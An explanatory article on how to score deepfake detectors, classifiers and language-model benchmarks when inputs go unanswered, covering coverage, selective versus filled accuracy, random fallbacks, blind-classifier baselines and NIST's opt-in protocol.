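# Declining to answer or guessing: how to score and handle inputs that an AI system cannot process

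## When a system cannot process an input

Classifiers, detectors and language models turn an input into an answer, such as the label "fake", a score between 0 and 1, or a letter in a multiple-choice test. Some inputs produce no usable answer. The file may be damaged or of a kind the method cannot judge, or the next program may be unable to read the output. Tests and products usually still need a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what value to record in these cases and how they count towards the system's score.

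Some deepfake detectors cannot process every file they are given. A deepfake is an image, video or recording generated or altered with AI to pass for real. Many detectors find a face, crop it and search the crop for traces of manipulation. This works badly on political material, which may show a burning flag or a protest filmed from above. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran commercial detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media. Incode, a tool meant for identity checks, rejected any file in which it found no face or only a very small one. BrandWell accepted only three image formats. In the results table, Lin and colleagues reported each of these two tools' accuracy on only the files it had accepted, and marked both names with an asterisk.

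Incode's figure for images was 91.07%. The table doesn't show how many images this figure is based on, and the number can't be worked out from the percentage, because 51 right answers out of 56 and 204 out of 224 both make 91.07%. Out of the full set of 232 images, 51 right answers would be 22% and 204 would be 88%.

### Three reasons for having no answer

Sometimes a system cannot process an input because its software fails. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe an ensemble of three detectors for AI-generated images, which they built, deployed and tried to break with 14 awkward inputs. The ensemble processed images with odd colour modes, an animated GIF and even a truncated PNG. A zero-byte file, an image with a corrupt checksum and a page of prose renamed as a .jpg stopped every detector. Software can also fail on valid inputs. On Apple's chips,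 a compilation bug made one of the three detectors return "not a number" for every image. Timeouts count as software failures too.

With language models, the problem is usually a reply that a grading program cannot read. In one comparison of image-scoring models, *VIEScore2* (2026) had to leave out 154 of 900 examples for GPT-5.6-terra because the program could not parse the score. When Lin and colleagues asked general-purpose models for the probability that an image was AI-generated, some replies came back in the wrong format, and sometimes a provider's content restrictions cut the reply off.

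In other cases the software works as intended, but the input lacks what the method analyses. *Feedback and Discussion* (Diduch, Guan and Lee, 2021), a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, gives two examples from media forensics. A tool that checks whether the light on a face is consistent should not respond to a picture without a face, and a tool that analyses JPEG compression should not respond to a file in another format. (NIST has its own scoring rules for systems that decline.) The limits can also be more arbitrary. Some of the detectors that *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested would not run on files above a certain length, or needed a face in a minimum number of frames.

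The remaining reason to decline is that the system has read the input and computed an answer, but its confidence in that answer is too low. In machine learning, declining for this reason has long been called the *reject option*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces its study back to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Formally, a model with a reject option is a function *m* that returns the ordinary prediction *h(x)* when it accepts an input *x*, and otherwise returns ∅, a symbol that is not one of the labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives a common rule, under which the model rejects an input if the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold *t*. A higher *t* generally means fewer errors and more rejections.

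Lin and colleagues let human labellers mark an item "Uncertain" and told them not to guess randomly. But their prompt told the language models to give a number every time, using a best estimate when uncertain.

Doubt differs from the other two reasons in what a missing answer conveys. If a detector declines because a video sits on the border between real and fake, that is information about the video. A decode error or an unsupported format is information about the pipeline, as Singh and colleagues put it, and by itself says little about whether the file is fake. (It may still happen that fakes crash the software more often than real files do. That has to be measured.)

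The distinction between inputs a system cannot process and inputs it declines to answer is not always clear. Hendrickx and colleagues divide rejection into *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right label, and *novelty rejection*, for inputs too unlike the training data. A flag could fall under novelty rejection, since it is unlike the faces on which a face-based detector trained. They also describe a "separated rejector", a filter that passes only the inputs it accepts to the predictor, which is roughly what a face-finder does. A practical test is to lower the confidence threshold, which produces an answer in a doubtful case but cannot give a face-based method a face to examine. The main subject here is failures and out-of-scope inputs, and the theory of the reject option is used where it helps with them.

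### What can stand in the gap

A *skipped input* is one for which the system produced no answer based on the input's content, such as the flag video that a face-based detector rejects. Skipped inputs are easy to overlook in testing. Singh and colleagues saw none among the 2,080 images in their two test sets, so they had to construct their own.

A *null prediction* is an explicit output that means "no answer" and that nobody can mistake for a label or a score. In the ensemble of Singh and colleagues it is the value `None`. Originally the code returned 0.0 when it could not decode an image, and on that system's scale 0.0 means "certainly real", so every unreadable file became a confident vote for authenticity. The same code had produced the data on which they trained the ensemble, so the error was in there as well. (The explicit null did not cure everything: with most of its detectors silent,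 the ensemble could still invert the verdict of those that had answered.)

A real answer can also look like a missing one. In *VIEScore2*, models mark the defective cells of an image on a grid. A model that replies "none" has predicted that the image is clean. A garbled grid contains no prediction, so *VIEScore2* does not count it as a correctly recognised clean image.

A *fallback* is what replaces an answer when the system skips an input. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) collected the fallbacks in the grading code of eight benchmarks for models that read both images and text. In one example, a yes-or-no question asked whether an industrial part was defective, and a model replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark, MMAD, picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however distant. It picked "Yes", which happened to be correct, so the model got the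 point. A grader that abstains would have marked the same reply wrong. Some other benchmarks in the audit insert a fixed default. Others, such as MMMU, a test of college-level questions, use a *random fallback*, which picks one of the options by chance.

Some replies that a parser cannot read still contain an answer, so they are not strictly skipped inputs. If a model writes "No." where the grader requires a letter, the fallback overwrites an answer that a human reader would have recognized immediately. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the replies that MMAD's parser could not handle, and the model had chosen an option in 23% of them.

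A fallback can also happen before the input reaches the model, where it is harder to see. When the face-based video detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds no face, it passes on a crop of the centre of the frame instead and still outputs a score of the usual form.

A random fallback is a small-scale example of a *blind classifier*, a program whose output does not depend on the input. Other examples are a coin flip and a program that labels everything "real". The *blind-classifier floor* is the expected score of such a program on a given test and metric. For accuracy, the floor is 50% on a test that is half fake and half real, but it can be much higher on an unbalanced test. Most of the material in the study by Lin and colleagues was fake. LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a free model, apparently labeled every item fake, which gave it an accuracy of 86% on images and 81.5% on videos.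 None of the three commercial video detectors in the study was as accurate as a program that labels everything fake.

### One run, three accuracies

Suppose a test set has 500 fake files and 500 real ones. A detector skips 200 files, and skipping is unrelated to whether a file is fake, so it skips 100 of each. Among the 800 files it processes, it catches 81% of the fakes and clears 99% of the real ones.

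| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 324 | 396 | 720 |
| Wrong | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Skipped | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All files | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that received a real answer, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. NIST calls it the trial response rate.

*Selective accuracy* is accuracy on the answered inputs only. The detector got 720 of 800 right, so its selective accuracy is 90%. Lin and colleagues report this kind of figure for Incode.

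*Strict accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of inputs, so a skipped file counts as wrong. Here it is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

*Filled accuracy* is accuracy over all inputs when a fallback supplies the answers for the skipped ones. If the fallback is a fair coin flip, it will get about 100 of the 200 skipped files right, bringing the total correct to about 820 out of 1,000, or 82%.

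The 90%, the 72% and the 82% all describe the same detector. Real reports show the same spread. *CodingVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made video, has an automatic colour scorer that produced scores for only 357 of the 423 clips that the model Opus 5.5 delivered, a coverage of 84.4%. The average over those 357 clips is 89.31, but it drops to 75.38 if the unscored clips count as zero. Those zeros penalise the model for the scorer's failures, even though labels for 15 of the unscored clips confirm the correct coloured object in all 15.

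One type of error in the table is the *false positive*, a harmless input that the system wrongly flags. The example has four, the real files that the detector called fake. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic source of false positives. On one collection of genuine conversations, all 16 detectors tested tended to give the same person a higher fake score when that person was not speaking.

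The *base rate* is the share of inputs that belong to the target class. Half the files in the example are fake, so the base rate is 50%, which is probably far higher than among ordinary uploads to a video site. *Precision* is the share of flagged inputs that belong to the target class. The detector flagged 328 files, of which 324 were fake, so its precision was 98.8%. Flipping a coin for each skipped file would add about 50 correct flags and 50 false ones.

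When a detector is part of a larger system, the system also has to do something when the detector gives no answer. A check that *fails open* lets the input through, so the site publishes the video that the detector could not read. A check that *fails closed* blocks the input, so the video stays offline, perhaps until a person has looked at it.

People who build and test such systems hold four main views on what to do with the 200 files. The first is that the system should answer every time, by coin flip if it has nothing better, so that all systems face the same complete test. The second is that it should return a null prediction, and its developers should publish coverage next to selective accuracy. The third, which is harsher, is that every missing answer should count as an error, because whoever sent the file needed a verdict and did not get one. The fourth is to assign one penalty to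 wrong answers and another to declining, and have the system decline whenever the penalty for doing so is lower than the expected penalty for answering.

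## The case for always giving an answer, by chance if need be

The case for guessing is mostly about tests. Tests are meant to compare systems, and two accuracies are hard to compare if they come from different sets of files. Guessing would be a poor way to moderate real uploads, because most of them are genuine and random answers would raise many false alarms.

Part of the study by Lin and colleagues has this difficulty. Some of their detectors judge cropped faces, so a face-finder first cropped 586 faces from the 232 images. Lin and colleagues excluded from the evaluation any image or video in which it found no face. A detector that judges whole frames doesn't need these exclusions. Leaving those files out makes the face-based detectors look better if the files are hard for all detectors and worse if they are easy, and the percentages alone don't show which is the case.

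Developers can also inflate a score that excludes unanswered files. Suppose a detector answers only the 100 files it is most confident about, out of 1,000, and gets 99 of them right. Its selective accuracy is 99%. If it has to toss a coin for the other 900, it gets about 549 of the 1,000 right, or 55%, compared with 82% for the detector in the earlier example under the same rule.

The coin rule removes the temptation to skip. With K possible labels, a random pick is right with probability 1/K, so a skipped input is worth 1/K of a point on average. An answer that has probability *p* of being right is worth *p*. Skipping therefore pays only when *p* is below 1/K, which means that the system expects to do worse than chance. A system with even a faint idea of the answer should give it. (A test that takes points off for wrong answers changes this sum.)

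Guessing also has a practical advantage, because many statistics need a value from every system for every input. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) measured how far three models that read images and text agreed with each other on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One of the models, gpt-5-nano, gave 154 replies with no readable option, which removed those questions from the comparison for all three models. Degtiarev and colleagues chose not to fill the gaps, and they warn that the lost questions are not a random selection. Random answers would have kept all 1,500 questions but lowered the measured agreement, because they would have matched the other models' answers only by chance.

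### Why a fair coin

If a system has to guess, it could also give the same label every time. The attraction of a fair coin is that its accuracy doesn't depend on how many of the files are fake. Let π be the base rate of fakes, and suppose the fallback answers "fake" with probability θ. It is right with probability

πθ + (1 − π)(1 − θ)

A fallback that guesses "real" or "fake" with equal probability is right half the time on average, whatever the mix of real and fake files. With any other odds, it does worse than that on some mixes. Always answering "real" is right 99% of the time if one file in a hundred is fake, but only about 14% of the time on the images that Lin and colleagues collected, most of which were fake.

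In *Extreme classification*, Bleakley and Ramdas (2026) prove a stronger result of this kind. In their setting, a classifier sees one labelled example from each of two classes and has to classify a third item. An adversary who knows the classifier's rule looks at the two examples and then picks which class the third item will come from. Bleakley and Ramdas show that a fair coin flip is the only rule that is right at least half the time whatever the two classes are. They also point out that if the class shares are known and unequal, always naming the likelier class does better than the coin.

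### Who does it

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test for language models with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If its grading code can't find an answer in a model's reply, it picks one of the question's options at random. The code first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, which is the format the prompt requests, and then for "Answer:" and a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, justify the random choice by saying that it "ensures consistent answer provision across all evaluations".

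Random choice has also been used in scoring people. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated human accuracy on a new version of MMMU, the college-level test mentioned earlier. Most questions in the new version had ten options instead of four. The researchers reused experts' answers to the old version rather than running a new study. Where an expert had left no detailed working, they picked one of the new options at random, and then they recalculated the accuracy.

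A system can always give an answer without guessing at random. The image model and the general video model in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* score the full frame without first looking for a face, so they score a burning flag the same way they score a portrait. The developers chose this design deliberately and kept it for every benchmark, including those on which other teams crop faces first. The flag's score may not be accurate, but it is based on the image rather than on chance.

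### Filled accuracy

The effect of a random fallback on accuracy is easy to work out. Take N inputs. The system answers a share *c* of them (the coverage) and gets a share *a* of those right (the selective accuracy), which makes *c·a*·N correct answers. It skips (1 − *c*)·N inputs, and a random pick among K labels is right on one in K of these on average. Dividing by N gives

filled accuracy = *c·a* + (1 − *c*)/K

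For the detector that skipped 200 of 1,000 files, this gives 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, as before.

That is an average, and individual runs will vary around it. The number of correct guesses among 200 coin flips has a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), which is about 7 files, or 0.7 percentage points on a test of 1,000. Two runs of the same detector on the same files can therefore easily differ by a percentage point.

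The noise gets worse if somebody runs the test repeatedly and keeps the best result. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate that one random classifier has an expected accuracy of 50% on 100 two-way questions, but the best of ten has an expected accuracy of 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 random classifiers for the best to reach that level. They then tried 200 prompts on each of a set of small tasks, for six language models, and kept the best prompt each time. It beat the usual baseline, the expected accuracy of one random classifier, in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, it did not beat the best of 200 random classifiers.

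When computing a detector's filled accuracy, the scorer can easily avoid the noise of random guessing by counting the skipped files and adding (1 − *c*)/K directly. This gives the same expected score, and nobody can improve it by guessing again.

A more serious weakness appears at *c* = 0, where the formula gives 1/K. A detector that crashed on every file gets 50%, the same as one that processed every file and learned nothing, and a bit less than a poor one. On MMLU-Pro, 83% of the questions have ten options and the average is 9.47, so guessing earns about 11%. If neither search found an answer in any of a model's replies, the model would still get about 11%. Gemma-2B, the weakest model in the results of Wang and colleagues, got 15.9% overall and 12.3% in law. Someone reading the leaderboard would think the model with no extracted answers was slightly weaker than Gemma-2B, when in fact its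 output format was broken.

Scores above the floor are ambiguous in the same way. A filled accuracy of 60% on a two-way test can come from a detector that answers every file and is right 60% of the time, or from one that answers a fifth of the files and gets all of those right.

Supporters of the rule have a partial reply. Subtract 1/K from both sides of the formula, and it becomes

filled accuracy − 1/K = *c* × (*a* − 1/K)

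So the margin over chance is the coverage times the margin over chance on the answered files, which in the example is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A detector that processed nothing has a margin of zero, whatever its raw score. The margin is a fairly sensible way to combine coverage and skill in one number, but neither can be recovered from the margin alone, and the two detectors with 60% still have the same margin of 0.10.

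### Floors for other metrics

To subtract the floor, we have to know it, and 1/K is only the expected accuracy of a uniform guesser. Other blind classifiers can do better, and other metrics have other floors. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) calculates these floors for tests with two labels. Its blind classifier flags a random subset of the test files, of a chosen size, and clears the rest. For most common metrics, the classifier's expected score has a simple formula, because the number of fakes in the subset follows a known distribution. The Dutch Draw baseline is the best expected score across all subset sizes.

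The table gives their floors for six metrics, both on a balanced test and on one in which 86% of files are fake, as in the image collection of Lin and colleagues. *Recall* is the share of fakes that the detector catches. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of fakes caught and the share of real files cleared. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* measures the correlation between predicted and true labels, from −1 to 1.

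| Metric | Best blind strategy | Floor | 50% fake | 86% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always the commoner label | larger of π and 1 − π | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Precision | Flag any number of files above zero | π | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Recall | Flag everything | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | Flag everything | 2π/(1 + π) | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | Any that uses both labels | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

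The F1 row is the most likely to mislead. A program that flags everything catches all the fakes, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the base rate π. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2π/(1 + π). On the collection that is 86% fake, that comes to 0.92, which would look good in most papers.

Real datasets vary just as much. In one of the standard datasets that van de Bijl and colleagues examined, records of a bank's marketing calls, 5,289 of 45,211 cases are positive, so the accuracy floor is 0.883 and the F1 floor is only 0.209. In a set of heart patients from Cleveland, 139 of 303 are positive, and the floors are 0.541 and 0.629. They trained five ordinary classifiers on the Cleveland data with default settings, and two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, had a lower F1 than a program that declares everyone ill. (The test had only about 30 patients, so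 luck may have played a part.)

The choice of fallback can change the score even on a balanced test. If the example detector fills its 200 gaps with coin flips, its F1 is about 0.806. If it calls all 200 files fake, its F1 rises to 0.825. Accuracy is 82% either way, and neither fallback uses the contents of the files. On an unbalanced test the choice affects accuracy too, because always guessing the more common label is right more often than flipping a coin. If the rules only require an answer every time, developers can pick whichever fallback suits the metric, so whoever runs the test has to prescribe the fallback as well.

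Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no blind classifier can beat the Dutch Draw, under two conditions. They formally define a blind classifier as *input-independent*, meaning that its predictions have the same probability distribution whatever the inputs are. The first condition is that the metric must not depend on the order of the files, and nearly all common metrics meet this condition. The second is that each classifier's score is averaged over all possible orders of the test set. Without this averaging, a blind program that prints a fixed list of labels would get a perfect score if the list happened to match the answer key.

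The proof uses the random order of the files, which makes a blind classifier's expected score depend only on how many files it flags. Every blind classifier therefore amounts to a mixture of "flag none", "flag one", and so on up to "flag all M", and its expected score is a weighted average of the scores for those counts. That average cannot exceed the highest of those scores, which the Dutch Draw achieves by always flagging the best number of files.

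The theorem covers only two labels. Pries and colleagues leave tests with more labels, such as multiple-choice questions, for later work. They also concede that for accuracy the baseline requires outside knowledge of which label is more common. A coin flip doesn't require this, so it remains the natural fallback for a system with no information about the mix of labels, even though it often scores below the best blind score.

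### When the answer is a score

Many detectors output a probability instead of a label. For these, the natural fallback is a constant 0.5 instead of a random guess. The reason is clearest with *log loss*, a metric for which lower is better. The penalty for each file is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the true label, and the log loss is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every file, regardless of the mix of labels.

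A fallback that flips a coin to answer 0 or 1 will sometimes give the true label probability zero, which makes the log loss infinite. A random number between 0 and 1 gives an average log loss of 1.0 per file, while a constant 0.5 gives 0.693. With the constant, the filled log loss is *c*·L + (1 − *c*) × 0.693, where *c* is the fraction of files processed and L is the log loss on those files.

Many entries in Facebook's public Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 scored near that floor. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that 2,114 teams took part and that "many submissions were simply random". Each submission had 90 hours to process 10,000 hidden clips, half of them fake, and the organisers ranked the submissions by log loss. On those clips, 60% of the submissions had a log loss of 0.69 or less, so the other 40% did roughly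 no better than a program that answers 0.5 for every clip.

A model could also do worse than random, because log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. About 84% of the training clips were fake. A model that had learned only this proportion, and answered 0.84 every time, would have had a log loss of about 1.0 on the balanced test.

The winning entry had a log loss of 0.4279. But half of the hidden clips came from the internet, and on these its log loss was 0.6605, only a little better than the 0.693 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The entry in third place overall had 0.7039 on the internet clips, which is worse than always answering 0.5. These detectors are old, so we can conclude little about current ones from their scores. But the example shows why reports should list the 0.693 next to the scores, since most readers can't interpret a log loss of 0.70 without it.

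Another common metric for scores is *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real file, with ties counting as half. *SynthForensics* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic videos of people, uses it to compare detectors and gives 50% as the value for random guessing. The Dutch Draw tables don't cover AUC because they are for metrics computed from labels, but the effect of replacing missing scores with 0.5 is easy to derive.

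Suppose the detector processes a share *c* of the fakes and the same share of the real files, and that whether it skips a file doesn't depend on how hard the file is. Let A be the AUC on the processed files. Let TPR be the share of processed fakes that score above 0.5, and TNR the share of processed real files that score below 0.5. We then draw one fake and one real file at random.

- With probability *c*², the detector processed both. The fake scores higher with probability A.
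- With probability *c*(1 − *c*), it processed the fake and skipped the real file, which gets 0.5. The fake scores higher if its own score is above 0.5, which has probability TPR.
- With probability *c*(1 − *c*), it skipped the fake and processed the real file. The fake's 0.5 is higher if the real file scored below 0.5, which has probability TNR.
- With probability (1 − *c*)², it skipped both. They tie at 0.5, which counts as half.

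Adding these up gives

filled AUC = *c*²A + *c*(1 − *c*)(TPR + TNR) + (1 − *c*)²/2

The example detector has a coverage of 0.8, a TPR of 0.81 and a TNR of 0.99. If its AUC on the processed files is 0.95, the filled AUC is 0.608 + 0.288 + 0.020, or about 0.92, a small loss for skipping a fifth of the test. If each skipped file were instead scored 0 or 1 by coin flip, chance would decide every pair that includes one, and the filled AUC would drop to about 0.79. The same missing files can therefore lower the AUC by 3 points or 16, depending on how the scorer records them.

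The formula depends on 0.5 being a meaningful midpoint. Some detectors give nearly every file a score above 0.5 and still rank fakes above real files quite well. Their TPR is close to 1 and their TNR close to 0, so a skipped file, scored 0.5, ranks below almost every processed file, as if the detector had confidently called it real. At *c* = 0 every pair ties and the AUC is exactly ½, so here too a broken detector gets the same score as an uninformative one.

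### Measuring the floor

These theoretical floors assume a program that uses nothing from the input. With questions about images, a model may instead get the question but not the picture. If the text alone reveals the answer, the measured floor is higher than 1/K.

Yue and colleagues found that language models with no access to the images answered some MMMU questions correctly. One question asked for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Llama-3-70B replied that it didn't see the image, but that the standard sequence was probably option A, which was right. To build MMMU-Pro, they had four text-only models attempt every question ten times, and required an answer even when a model replied that it needed the image. They removed a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times out of ten. They then added more answer options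 to make guessing harder. A random choice earns 24.9% on the four-option version and 12.8% on the ten-option version, while always choosing the most frequent letter earns 27.8% and 12.1%.

Models can also learn patterns in a benchmark's questions. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no image often describe one anyway, in terms indistinguishable from their descriptions of real images, and use the imagined picture to choose the right option. Just naming the dataset in the prompt raised their accuracy significantly. The models had probably learned these patterns from published test questions in training.

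How far the measured floor is above chance depends on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark with no sizeable group of questions that can be answered from the text alone, and six open models lost 34 to 61 percentage points on its basic questions without the image. *DatBench* (2026) accounts for the guessing rate when identifying bad questions. It counts how many models answer each question correctly without the image, and treats a four-option question as suspect only when more than a quarter of them do.

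Even a strong current model's blind score can be mostly luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reran GPT-6 Astra, its best performer, on all 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Asked whether a seated musician could reach the orchestra's director, it correctly answered no, but invented the reason that the director was too far away. Requiring three passes in a row is an easy way to lower scores from guessing, since a coin flip gets a two-way question right once with probability ½ but three times in a row with probability ⅛. Repetition doesn't help when the question's wording gives away the answer. One task asked what had created a "muddy channel" that rescue workers were clearing, and a flood or mudslide is a fair guess without any picture.

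The audit by Degtiarev and colleagues applies the same treatment to MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers had already removed the ones that models could solve without the image. They ran three models with and without the images. On 303 questions, or 20.2%, the three models together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. To estimate how much of this was coincidence, they shuffled the no-image results across questions 999 times, and on average 17.0% of questions still matched. No shuffle reached 20.2%, and the 3.2-point excess comes mostly from mathematics and science, where knowledge might replace the picture. An unchanged score doesn't mean that the text gave the answer away, since all three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three answered correctly without the image on only 26.

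The audit also shows how a random fallback can change a measurement of this kind. Without the images, 67.5% of gpt-5-nano's replies contained no readable option, against 20.5% and 1.1% for the other two models. Degtiarev and colleagues recorded such replies as abstentions and excluded them from the votes between models. A random fallback would have marked about a quarter of gpt-5-nano's unreadable replies correct, adding about 17 points to its accuracy without images. With the images, 10.3% of its replies were unreadable, so the fallback would have added less than 3 points. Using the fallback in both runs would therefore have made the images look about 14 points less useful to that model than scoring unreadable replies as zero.

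## The case for returning nothing and reporting how often

Supporters of the null prediction would rather give no answer for files the system can't process and report how many there are. Random guesses would complete the test, but they would have nothing to do with the files.

The main argument for returning nothing is that guesses make the real answers less useful. The example detector flags 81% of the fakes it processes and 1% of the real files, so a "fake" verdict is 81 times as likely for a fake as for a real file. A coin flip is equally likely to flag either. If the system flips a coin for each file it can't process, it flags 74.8% of all fakes and 10.8% of all real files, and the ratio drops to about 7. The user can't tell which verdicts came from the coin, so every "fake" verdict is much weaker evidence.

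A constant score of 0.5 has a similar problem, because it looks like a finding that the image is borderline. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users of commercial detectors tend to take the output at face value and cannot test the tools extensively. The message "no face found" is more useful to them than "50% fake".

Publishing coverage and selective accuracy also lets readers calculate strict and filled accuracy. If a detector answers only the 100 files it is most confident about out of 1,000, its developer has to report "99% accuracy, 10% coverage", and few people will be impressed by accuracy on so small a share of the files.

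### The Media Forensics Challenge

NIST tried this approach at some scale. From 2017 to 2020 it ran yearly tests for MediFor, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop automatic checks on the integrity of images and videos. Systems gave each file a confidence score, with higher scores meaning that manipulation was more likely. The manipulations ranged from pasted-in objects to blurring, and many teams' tools looked for only one kind of trace.

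If a face-lighting tool were marked wrong on landscapes, its score would depend more on the mix of pictures in the test than on the quality of the tool. NIST therefore introduced an *opt-in* protocol that "sought to not penalize systems for declining to respond" (Guan and Fiscus, 2020, *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk*).

The permission to decline had a limit. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *MediFor Nimble Challenge Evaluation 2017*, told the teams that a system should respond if and only if a response was appropriate given "only the imagery and imagery metadata". They added that the protocol was not a general "shunt" for failures to read or process a file. So a tool for JPEG compression could decline a PNG, but its developers could not use the protocol to excuse a crash on a valid JPEG. Without this limit, unreliable software could pass for specialised software.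 (The wording doesn't settle whether low confidence is a good enough reason, since a system computes its confidence from the imagery too.)

By 2019 the output format had separate codes for these cases. NIST's *Media Forensics Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2018) lists six for images:

| Status of the file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Processed | The system analysed the file and gave a score |
| NonProcessed | The system failed in some way |
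| OptOutAll | The system chose not to process the file |
| OptOutDetection | It marked where the edits were, but gave no verdict on the file |
| OptOutLocalization | It gave a verdict, but did not mark the edits |
| FailedValidation | The output failed NIST's format check |

Video systems had two more codes, for declining to identify when an edit occurred or where in the frame it was. A system could also opt out of part of an image by reserving one pixel value for the areas it did not judge. Each team had to document how its system decided when to opt out.

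For systems that used the protocol, NIST reported coverage, which it called the *trial response rate*. It also reported scores over all files, which it later called *holistic*, and opt-in scores over only the processed files.

The holistic score needs a number for every file, and the 2019 rules set it to 0 for any file that the system had declined or failed to process. On NIST's scale, 0 is the strongest possible score for "not manipulated", as it was in the ensemble whose code returned 0.0 for unreadable images. Unlike the ensemble, NIST kept a status code with the zero, so it could still remove the declined files.

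### What the two scores measure

The gap between the holistic and opt-in scores can be enormous. Suppose a system answers a share *c* of the fakes and the same share of the real files, its AUC on those files is A, and every declined file scores 0. Compare a random fake with a random real file, as before. With probability *c*² the system answered both, and the fake ranks higher with probability A. Otherwise the chances are even, because an answered file outranks a declined one and two declined files tie. So

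holistic AUC = ½ + *c*²(A − ½)

This is also the expected AUC if a coin flip scores each declined file 0 or 1. Because *c* is squared, the formula heavily penalizes specialist tools. A tool that answers only 8% of the files gets 0.503, even if it is perfect on those files.

One tool in the 2017 test was close to this case. Binghamton University entered a detector based on sensor noise, the faint pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. It responded to 8% of the images, presumably because it needs a reference pattern for the camera. Fiscus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.849 on those images and 0.514 on the full set. A programme manager who looked only at the full-set score would have discarded a useful tool.

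For another system the AUC moved the other way, from 0.523 on all images to 0.436 on the ones it answered. Its answers were worse than chance, and yet its holistic score was slightly better. This can happen if a system answers more of the fakes than of the real files. Call the two shares *c*₁ and *c*₀, and the formula becomes

holistic AUC = ½ + (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/2 + *c*₁*c*₀(A − ½)

If the declined files all had the lowest score, as under the 2019 rules, this system must have answered for a larger share of the fakes than of the real files, by at least 4.5 percentage points. In that case, whether it responded was better evidence of manipulation than its score was. The opt-in score alone doesn't show this, so it would help to publish separate response rates for fakes and real files.

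In 2017, 16 of the 31 systems for detecting manipulated images used the opt-in protocol. Nine of them responded to more than 90% of the images. The other seven responded to 43% or less, and two of those to only 3%.

For the 2019 image test, Diduch and colleagues plotted each system's opt-in AUC against its response rate, with the word "Better" on both axes. The highest opt-in AUC was 0.886, at a response rate of 0.84. At a 5% false alarm rate, the same system detected 50.7% of the manipulated images. If it declined manipulated and real images equally often, its holistic AUC would be about 0.77 by the formula.

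The chart is a sensible way to present such results because readers who need an answer for nearly every file and readers who are assembling a team of specialists can each look at the end that suits them. But it has only one point per system, so it doesn't show how the AUC would change if a system answered more or fewer files. Showing that requires a risk-coverage curve.

### When the evaluator picks the files

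The opt-in protocol lets the system choose the files. NIST also used *selective scoring*, in which the evaluator chooses them. NIST's partners had recorded the editing steps behind each manipulated image, so an evaluator could search these records for, say, all images with a cloned region and score every system on the same subset.

Selective scoring keeps all the unmanipulated files and filters only the manipulated ones. An image with the selected edit stays in even if it also has other edits, while an image with only other edits is dropped. Under the opt-in protocol, a system can remove unmanipulated files as well as manipulated ones. The developers still had some influence under selective scoring, since they declared their system's limits and suggested a suitable query.

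Results differed a lot between subsets, and rankings changed too. *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) reports one system with an AUC of 0.81 on all manipulations and 0.97 on images "laundered" through social media. In *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020), the team with the third-best AUC on the full image test (0.74) came first on cloned regions (0.81).

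This is a fairer way to compare tools than letting each system pick its own files, because no system can improve its score by avoiding hard cases. However, the subsets can be very small. Of the 5,750 manipulated images in the 2019 query table, 2,342 contained a splice but only 22 contained a manipulated face, so each face image accounted for 4.5 percentage points of the detection rate for faces.

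Selective scoring also relies on knowledge that no user has. The evaluator knows that an image contains a cloned region, but a clone detector in use has to process whatever images it is given. Unlike selective scoring, the opt-in protocol tests whether a tool can detect from the file alone that it can't provide a useful result. A project to combine many specialised tools needs both measurements.

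### How the response rate disappeared

The response rate is easily left out, even in NIST's own later publications. In 2018 a system that declined a file still had to enter a response, which counted under full scoring. Lee and colleagues' summary of that year's results describes the opt-in protocol and the response rate but presents only full and selective scores, "for simplicity".

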